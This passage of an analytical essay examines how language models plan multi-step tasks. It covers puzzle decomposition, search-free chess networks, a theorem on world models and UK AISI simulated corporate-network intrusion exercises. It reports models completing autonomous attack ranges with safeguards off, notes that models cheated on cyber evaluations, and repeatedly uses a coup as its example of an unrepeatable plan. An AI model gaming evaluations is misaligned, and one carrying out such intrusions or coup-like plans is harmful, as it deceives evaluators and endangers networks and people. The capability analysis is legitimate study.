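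### How much of the plan the prompt contained

Every MAKER call gave the model the same strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. For an even number of disks, these rules determine the whole solution, so the model did not have to work out the order of the steps. The smallest disk makes 524,288 of the moves and could go to either of two pegs each time, and the word "clockwise" specifies which one.

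The model did not choose the steps either. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the definition of a step is "given a priori" and leave open how to discover good decompositions. An ordinary program made the calls in sequence, counted the votes and rejected malformed answers. The model read a position, applied the rule and wrote down the next position. Writing down the next position simulates one move ahead, and the system did this for every move before going on.

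Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution and not insight, by which they mean coming up with ideas and strategies. They also report that models given no strategy most often suggest this one. So a model could probably have supplied the strategy itself, but it would have drawn on a precedent for solving the whole puzzle, which people have explained many times. Familiarity with the million individual moves would not have produced the strategy. The planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues are better evidence about choosing steps, because the models received no strategy for them.

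MAKER provides a practical test of whether steps are small enough. For each step, the model must be reasonably likely to give the right answer, and no wrong answer can be more likely. The researchers could measure this in advance because they could use the rule to work out every correct move, but nobody has the right answers in advance for a new plan. A plan may also have several good next steps, and MAKER counts only identical answers as agreeing, so the good ones could split the vote and let a common bad one win.

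Meyerson and colleagues also face the granularity problem. They note that anything a language model does breaks down into simple operations on a computer chip, and they hope that many tasks have a more useful decomposition between those operations and the whole task. In a preliminary experiment, they used calls to GPT-4.1 mini to propose decompositions of multiplication problems and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit by five-digit problems and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This goes further than the Tower of Hanoi run, though splitting a multiplication into smaller ones is a method children learn at school.

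### Moves that a separate call keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried separate calls and voting on Checkers Jumping, and the method failed within 200 moves. They also supplied a strategy, which was much more helpful than the backtracking search in the Apple study. Their prompt describes three patterns around the empty cell that make the puzzle unsolvable. One is two neighbouring red checkers just to the right of the empty cell, unless they have already reached their final places. The model has to work out the board after each legal move and choose any move that avoids these patterns, so it must simulate one move ahead but doesn't need to search further.

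In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning model o4-mini made errors at a fairly even rate, never above 8 per cent on any move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On those moves it also tended to give the same wrong answer, so that answer won the vote. If three moves each had the 23 per cent chance of success in the example above, the model would get all three right about once in 80 attempts, however accurate it was on the others.

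In most of the errors, the model chose a correct move but then wrote down the wrong board, usually because it had miscounted a long row of checkers of the same colour. On its hardest steps with 13 checkers a side, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. When Pushkin and Abbé supplied the move and asked o4-mini only for the new board, it did little better than when it also had to choose the move.

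Each move included copying a row of 27 cells, and the errors came from the copying, so a single move was not the smallest step. A move changes only two of those cells, and an ordinary program could update the board without error, but the experiment did not allow tools. The notation also matters, as it did for Korf's Eight Puzzle. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, so a missing one is easy to notice. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, but they did not test this.

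Separate calls also prevent the model from detecting earlier mistakes. If one call omits a checker from the board, the next call starts from that incorrect board. GPT-5.2 sometimes did better with less decomposition, when each call could include any number of moves. Smaller steps had removed helpful information along with the distracting history.

### Looking eight moves ahead where the answers disagree

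Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, restores some of that information. For every position, it first queries the model for the next move several times in separate calls and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. Otherwise, the model writes out eight-move sequences, with the board after each move, from both the current position and the position one move earlier. LEAD discards any sequence from the earlier position that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

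The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Larger puzzles were not always harder. With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved 20 per cent of puzzles at n = 13, all at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96 per cent at n = 16. This makes sense if success depends on whether a particular size contains a position that the model misreads. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at all four sizes and 80 per cent at n = 17, where voting alone solved none. But Qwen3-235B, another reasoning model, solved every puzzle at n = 14 with voting alone and only 84 per cent with LEAD.

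The hard steps also differed between models, so they are probably not intrinsic to the puzzle. No one could have predicted them from the list of moves alone. "Slide a red checker forward" is the same familiar action in every position, but whether o4-mini can carry it out depends on the row of checkers beside it and on how the model reads that row.

LEAD's longer sequences seem mainly to help the model keep an accurate record of the board, since the rule already identifies a safe move without looking eight moves ahead. When Pushkin and Abbé cut the sequences off at the current move, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76 to 28 per cent. When they used only sequences that started at the current position, it fell to zero, so starting one move earlier mattered even more than continuing past the current move.

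At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from that position, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and 100 per cent of the time when it started two moves earlier. The model could make the move and write down the board correctly when it reached that position from an easier one. In terms of the granularity problem, the step was familiar enough as part of a short sequence but not on its own.

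Writing out eight moves at every step would have been wasteful, and it slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the easy steps. LEAD does it only when answers disagree, but o4-mini still used about seven million tokens per solution at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. LEAD also doesn't check further when every call makes the same mistake. If nine calls in ten give the same wrong answer, 17 calls will all give it about 17 per cent of the time. For the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70, because with fewer, all the answers too often gave the same wrong board.

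## Chess played without search

In Checkers Jumping, the same familiar move could be easy in one position and hard in another. Chess separates familiarity with moves from familiarity with positions more completely. The usual notation for chess programs has only 1,968 possible moves, such as "e2 to e4", and a program trained on millions of games has seen practically all of them. But soon after the opening, most games reach a position that has never occurred before, so a player must usually choose among familiar moves without a precedent for the whole position.

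Chess programs usually deal with a new position by explicit search, trying out moves and replies. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind study first posted as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, score every legal move in every position by its chance of winning. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without trying out the opponent's replies.

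The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and it found the complete solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have done this by recalling positions, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training. In ordinary test games, 14.7 per cent of positions had appeared in training, mostly from the opening. The "grandmaster" label is more doubtful. The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that nobody has tested such networks in slow games, which would be needed to settle the claim.

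Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested their network on positions less like its training data. The network, also with 270 million parameters, consistently chose legal moves even in positions very unlike any it had trained on, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, it adapted its basic strategy but played worse than programs that search.

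### Simulation done in advance

The main qualification is that Stockfish produced the scores by searching for 50 milliseconds per move, which adds up to about 24 years of computing on a single machine. The consequences of these moves were therefore simulated, but before the game and mostly in other positions. Korf's macros for Rubik's cube also stored the results of a search, but his table had an exact entry for every case that could arise, whereas the chess network has to estimate scores for positions that Stockfish never examined.

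These estimates don't fully replace a search during the game. A rating difference of d points predicts that the stronger player will take a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had supplied its scores 2711, so Stockfish should take about 91 per cent of the points. A cleaner comparison uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with search. Its move-choosing network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 steps of search per move. The network's training is the same in both cases, and the version with search should take about 96 per cent of the points.

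Stockfish also scored the moves that players didn't choose. Its 15.3 billion scores cover about 530 million positions, or roughly 29 moves per position. A history of the conquest of Mexico, by contrast, describes what happened after Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, but not what would have happened had he stayed on the coast. A language model that learns from histories gets the outcome of only one choice per situation, and no engine like Stockfish exists to evaluate the other choices in a coup.

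An experiment with smaller networks suggests that training on the scores of all legal moves helps, though perhaps only because it provides more data. A network trained this way solved 83 per cent of the puzzles, while one trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move solved 66 per cent. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same number of training examples, most of the difference disappeared.

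### Won games that the network failed to finish

The network sometimes reached an overwhelming position and then failed to make progress towards checkmate. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a chance of winning, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as a 100 per cent chance. The training therefore did not favour quick mates over slow ones. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. The network also had no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it could abandon that mate and start another. Each move kept the win available, but the longer game left more chances for a mistake.

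The network also received only the current board as input, so it could not detect repeated positions, which matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues added two fixes. The first gave a score of 50 per cent to any move that would cause a third repetition. The second applied when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish also rated them as winning. The system then played the one that Stockfish rated highest. The network's games on Lichess were therefore not entirely without search, although this second fix applied only in positions that were already winning.

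The wandering comes from what the scores measure. If they had accurately counted the moves left until mate, choosing the lowest number each time would have finished the game without looking ahead. But accurate scores are harder to learn for distant mates. Miłosz and colleagues tested a newer Leela network, whose design Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. The network had learned to predict the share of Leela's search that each possible move receives, but in this test it played without search. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network made kept the forced mate.

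| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column is each success rate divided by the one above it. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, so this ratio estimates how often the network gets the first move right, though only roughly, because the puzzles at each length are different. The ratio falls as the mates get longer. It would stay constant if the network made slips at a constant rate, as in the p^L calculation for the Tower of Hanoi. The first move therefore gets harder to choose when the mate is further away, although it is the same kind of move.

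A network can also get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a large set of them rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original version. One likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning move, whereas most positions in a game do not, and a player who keeps looking for one will make unsound attacks.

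### Future moves inside the network

The program around the network does no search, but the network itself could still be working out later positions before it produces a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of this in an earlier, 15-layer Leela network. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square without changing the rest.

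They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, its numbers for h4 should affect that choice before any rook has moved there.

Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra piece. They picked changes that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the difference would depend on more than how the board looked. They ran the network on both versions, copied its internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the probability it gave the correct move fell.

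In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the current move, the most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50 to about 37 per cent.

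Two further tests supported the same conclusion. One of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network controls how much information passes from the square of the next move to the square of the current one. Setting this number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the square of the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used the internal numbers of an untrained copy of the network.

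This is good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. But the evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they require looking ahead, and it covers only a single line of play. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, perhaps because it was usually obvious. The network had also learned from the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it may have learned to compute this way because it was the easiest way to reproduce those results.

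In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of future moves in the same network up to the seventh move, counting both players' turns, which is the player's fourth. The traces of the seventh move were weak and depended heavily on the type of position. Part of the network that carried information back from the third move to the first also seemed to carry it back from the fifth. In positions with two about equally good moves, disturbing the continuation of one often made the network favour the other, as one would expect if it evaluates both. Cruz could not say whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

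The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds. A network that has learned to clear a rook's path to a square where it would give mate has learned a pattern about a position that does not exist yet. If the network applies the pattern again to the resulting position, it has simulated two steps using only familiar ones, much as the small transformers did when they wrote out each intermediate string.

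### Solutions that the last layers overrule

A network can also compute a good continuation but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same Leela network would have chosen if its later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

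The network seemed to look ahead normally in these puzzles, since the tests used by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved giving up material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it generally preferred safety, which suits most positions. They shifted the network's internal numbers to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

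The training method was not directly to blame. Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that had produced the network's training data, and on average it devoted 93 per cent of its effort to the correct move. If the positions had been in the training data, the network would have been trained to play that move. They were apparently so rare that a habit learned from other positions determined the network's choice instead. A model could fail in the same way on an unusual plan that starts with a sacrifice. It could predict the benefit and still choose the ordinary step.

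*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in the newer network. White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate raised the queen move's probability to 92 per cent. Such errors are very rare, as the table of mates shows, but an irrelevant detail can make the network respond to a familiar position as if it were a different one.

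Training without search recovers some of these moves. Miłosz and colleagues let the newer network play against itself, choosing moves without search and learning from how its estimate of the outcome changed after each one. Its success rate on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77 to 81 per cent, but its playing strength barely changed. In most of the newly solved puzzles, the network had already ranked the right move second or third. It did not recover any solution to which it had originally given a probability of less than about 5 per cent.

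### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

The chess experiments required access to the inside of a network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, proves that anyone who can observe enough of a capable agent's choices can work out the effects of its actions. "Planning without a world model" may therefore be impossible for any generally capable planner, however it works inside.

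The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, in which the chance P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

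In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 30 per cent of the time. The agent can choose between two goals. One is to ring a bell and then push the door 50 times, with at most k of the pushes opening it. The other is to switch on a lamp and then push the door 50 times, with *more* than k opening it. A competent agent rings the bell if k is 25 and switches on the lamp if k is 5. An observer who tries every k will see the agent's choice change at around 15, and 15/50 gives the door's probability of opening. The observer doesn't need to look inside the agent or ask it for a prediction.

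Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The 50 pushes need a depth of 101, because each push involves two sub-goals (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting a particular result) and the bell or lamp adds one more. If the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the estimate for the door is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. A depth of 10,001 reduces that margin to 0.7 points, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it achieves that share of the best possible rate on long enough goals.

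The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If pushing the door sets off an alarm once in 1,000 times, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five times that probability, so an agent could satisfy the condition without having learned that there is an alarm. Such a rare event may decide the outcome of a high-stakes plan that gets only one attempt.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result. If the goal is for the door to be open after one action, and waiting never opens it, pushing is the best choice whether it works 1 per cent of the time or 99, so the agent's choice doesn't show how likely the door is to open. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can learn more about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. A longer goal forces the agent to weigh one chance against another, so the probabilities affect its choices.

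The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues compares its options one move at a time, as these agents do, but its goal is distant because its scores estimate who will win the whole game.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that completely failed at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, and showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

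### Containing a model and running one

The theorem allows for an agent that acts competently without simulation. A huge table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover the door's probability from it, but using the table involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem does rule out broad competence *without information* about what actions do. A planner may have obtained that information from its own experience, other people's records or somebody else's search.

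But such a table would quickly become too large to exist. With only two possible sub-goals and sequences of five, there are 32 sequences, and about 4.3 billion goals, since a goal may accept any selection of sequences. With sequences of ten, the number of goals has more than 300 digits. An agent that handles all of these must calculate its answers from something much more compact, and a model of the world is an obvious candidate. This is a reason to suspect that general planners run their models, but it is not proof, because a good set of general rules could also be compact. One such rule is to put every block on the table before building.

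In LeCun's dispute with the composition researchers, the theorem supports a weak version of the claim that planners need world models. It does not support the claim that networks trained on text cannot have one, because it applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it was trained. A language model that met the theorem's conditions would contain a world model.

It is less clear whether the theorem extends to an unprecedented plan. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, because the agent must be able to return to the door repeatedly. In a game of chess, captured pieces never come back, and a failed coup is just as hard to undo. The theorem also concerns agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, while the chess networks pursue only one. A planner built for a single irreversible plan could therefore fall outside the theorem, and would then need either good stored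 estimates for the situations it meets or some way to work out what happens next.

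## Simulated network attacks built from catalogued techniques

Someone who breaks into a company's computer network sees very little of it at first and has to discover the rest. Researchers have put language models in that position in simulated networks. These simulations are useful for studying the granularity problem because security experts have already catalogued the steps of such attacks at several levels of detail.

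### What counts as a known attack

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the catalogue, ATT&CK, which draws mostly on reports of real intrusions. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the catalogue's levels.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Why the intruder acts | To get hold of login details |
| Technique | How the intruder does it | Copying them from a computer's operating system |
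| Sub-technique | A more specific way of doing it | Copying them from one particular place in that system |
| Procedure | What a known group actually did | One group's use of certain tools against a certain victim |

An attack can have a precedent at one level of detail but not at another. A group that copies login details with a tool it has just written uses a known technique in a new procedure. Almost every attack has a precedent at the level of tactics, because intruders' goals rarely change. Procedures vary too much for anyone to list them all in advance.

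Strom and colleagues argue for a level of detail between outlines of an attack's phases and databases of software flaws. They think the outlines don't show how one action relates to another, and the databases contain little about when an intruder could use each flaw. They chose techniques because defenders can match countermeasures to them. That is a good reason for defenders to use techniques, but it doesn't show that a language model can plan with steps of that size.

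What counts as a technique also depends on the catalogue's editors. By 2020 some entries had become very broad and others very narrow, and MITRE added sub-techniques partly to even them out. When intruders do something new, the editors can create a technique for it, file it as a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry to include it. One technique covers breaking in through a flaw in any public-facing program. An attack through a previously unknown flaw therefore has a precedent at this level, although finding the flaw may be the hardest part.

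### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The designers built in a 32-step route, from exploring the network to taking data out of it. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its own way through.

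Each step is a checkpoint on the planted route, and a model must pass most of them in order. The average checkpoint would take an expert nearly 40 minutes, so it can contain many separate actions. TechInformed notes that the later checkpoints need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore done less than half of the work.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a run, finishing three out of ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The newest averages come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run them.

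| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as tested in April | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable American models by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. Performance also improved between versions of the same model. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These counts call for some caution because AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model that reaches the end may not have taken every step as the designers intended.

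Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the results depend heavily on that limit. On AISI's chart, as The Decoder describes it, the scores of older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while those of the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. A low token limit would have hidden much of the difference between the models, and a model that reached the limit was not necessarily stuck.

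*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones across different kinds of task. Spreading the same number of tokens over several attempts helped least in tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its changes. The Last Ones is one such task. Login details that a model finds early in a run may still work much later, but a fresh attempt has to find them again.

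### Missing skills or missing links

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that progress curves alone cannot show why. The model may have lacked the skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan.

AISI also tests individual skills in separate tasks, and the results give some evidence that linking skills together is a distinct problem. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty, yet Opus 4.6 got five steps further through the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours, but in the same report it completed only three of ten runs through The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both seem to have had more skills than they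 could link together. But the separate tasks may not cover whatever GLM-5.2 needed after step 11, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has so few networks.

A second exercise, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing parts, although one might expect models to fail on the industrial equipment, where the material is least familiar. The later version completed three out of ten runs.

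The numbers for Mythos Preview in April also suggest where it had trouble. Suppose it had the same chance p of passing every step, and each run ended at the first step it failed. Three complete runs in ten would then imply p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 0.963, and the average number of steps passed would be

p + p² + … + p³² ≈ 18.

The actual average was 22, so the failures probably came later than they would have at a constant failure rate. This fits TechInformed's description of the later steps as harder, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

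A more direct test would start GLM-5.2 at step 12 with all the information that a successful run would have found by then. If it failed, it would probably lack the skill that the step requires, whereas a pass would mean that its difficulty was in reaching the step with the right information. The test would also show how much a model loses by summarising its own work. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, which used nearly the same set-up as the network runs, the model replaced its earlier notes with a summary whenever they grew too long. Such a summary can omit a detail that looks unimportant in the first hour but turns out to be essential later.

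### Looking instead of predicting

The planning problems with hundreds of blocks required a model to commit to the whole plan before any of it was carried out. In a network exercise, the model takes an action, reads the result and then decides what to do next, so it doesn't have to predict what is on the next machine if it can look. Cortés could also wait for the result of most moves before choosing another, but he could not repeat a lost battle. A model whose command fails usually gets an error message and can try something else.

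Harmless retries greatly improve the chance of success, as feedback after every step did in the toy plan. A model with an even chance of getting each of 32 steps right completes the route about once in four billion runs if it has one try per step, and 97 per cent of the time if it has ten. With ten tries, it needs no more advance information about the network, but it must be able to detect when a try has failed.

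The models could notice failure more easily than progress. The evaluators told them whether they had completed the whole task, but gave no signal for partial progress. A model can see what an action did on the network, but not whether the result will be useful 15 steps later. Progress is sometimes obvious, as when a machine that had refused access now allows it. At other times the model has to judge which of several discoveries is worth pursuing. Written accounts of earlier intrusions can make the next step familiar in context, because they record what people did after finding similar things.

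Observation therefore replaces much, but not all, of the prediction a planner would otherwise need. Trying every action is too slow, so the model must still make some prediction about which ones are worth trying.

### Networks with no planted route

Experts built The Last Ones and made sure that its 32 steps connect, so its results allow two readings. Someone who thinks familiar steps are enough can point out that the models had never seen this network and still found the order of the steps. On this reading, the models didn't need a precedent for the whole attack, only for its techniques, and some ability to fit those techniques to the machines at hand.

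A sceptic can answer that the designers had already done the part that matters for an unprecedented plan by making sure that known techniques could reach the goal. The models still had to search for the planted route, but a solution was guaranteed to exist, just as a chess puzzle always contains a winning move. Most real combinations of familiar actions don't reach the goal, and a planner usually has no guarantee that any of them will.

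AISI's newest exercise, "Zero Energy", has no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with much stronger security. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the exercise and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on The Last Ones, never solved it.

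This result makes the sceptic's objection much weaker, since two models succeeded although nobody had planted a route for them. Sol's failure shows that success on a planted route doesn't guarantee success without one. But Zero Energy also has different defences from The Last Ones, so the comparison can't show whether the defences or the missing route stopped Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 63 per cent, so Sol could sometimes succeed without a planted route.

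Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one.

It is harder to say whether known techniques were enough. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models devised new techniques when they met obstacles. AISI observed that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, which models had not done in any earlier exercise. ATT&CK's editors might not call the results new techniques, however. They could list a new way past a particular protection as a new technique, a new sub-technique, or another procedure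 under an existing one. One could therefore say that precedent at the level of techniques was enough for this run if the new method is filed as a procedure, but not if it gets its own entry.

The experiments are informative whatever the label. To test a hypothesis, a model has to work out what it would see if the hypothesis were true, which is a small simulation. So the hardest exercise seems to have required more prediction than the easier one. But each prediction covered only the next experiment, and the model could check it with little effort before relying on it.

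A smaller case fits the idea of familiar steps in a new combination better. In July 2026 AISI described using several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found an attack that chained five independent steps, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive, had not put it together themselves, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one example, but the platform was not built as a test, so no designer had planted the route or chosen its length.

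### When a failed try can end the attack

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. It also had no real users, and the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

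A failed attempt therefore used little more than time and tokens. A full run of 100 million tokens through The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In a defended network, a failed attempt can also alert someone who shuts the intruder out.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability q, and each failure has a probability d of ending the attack. Otherwise the model tries again, as often as it likes. Only two outcomes can settle a step: a success, with probability q on each try, or a fatal failure, with probability (1 − q)d. The chance that success comes first is q / (q + (1 − q)d), so the chance of completing 32 steps is

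(q / (q + (1 − q)d))³².

| Chance that a failure ends the attack (d) | Completes the route if half of all tries succeed | Completes the route if nine tries in ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 73% | 97% |
| 5% | 21% | 84% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 49% |
| 100% | 1 in 4 billion | 3% |

In the top row, the more accurate model only finishes sooner, after about 36 tries instead of 64. In the lower rows, whether it finishes at all depends on how well it chooses before acting. An exercise without defenders matches the top row, so its score doesn't measure how good a model's predictions are, because a model can make up for poor predictions with more tries. In a real attack, unlike in this calculation, a failure may warn the defenders without ending the attack, which makes every later step harder.

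Complete runs raise the same problem on a larger scale. Each run in the exercise is a separate attempt, so a failed run does not affect the next one. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one run in ten, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten fresh networks, but only a 10 per cent chance in a single attempt. AISI reports both the average number of steps and the number of complete runs, but for a plan that nobody can repeat, only the chance of finishing on the first attempt matters.

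Most plans combine steps that can be retried with steps that cannot. Someone planning a coup can study a building for weeks and learn from every visit, much as a model explores a network. Asking an officer to join the plot may not allow a second attempt, because the officer may report the conversation. Network exercises provide good evidence that models can handle the exploration, but much less evidence about whether a model would know which officer to ask.
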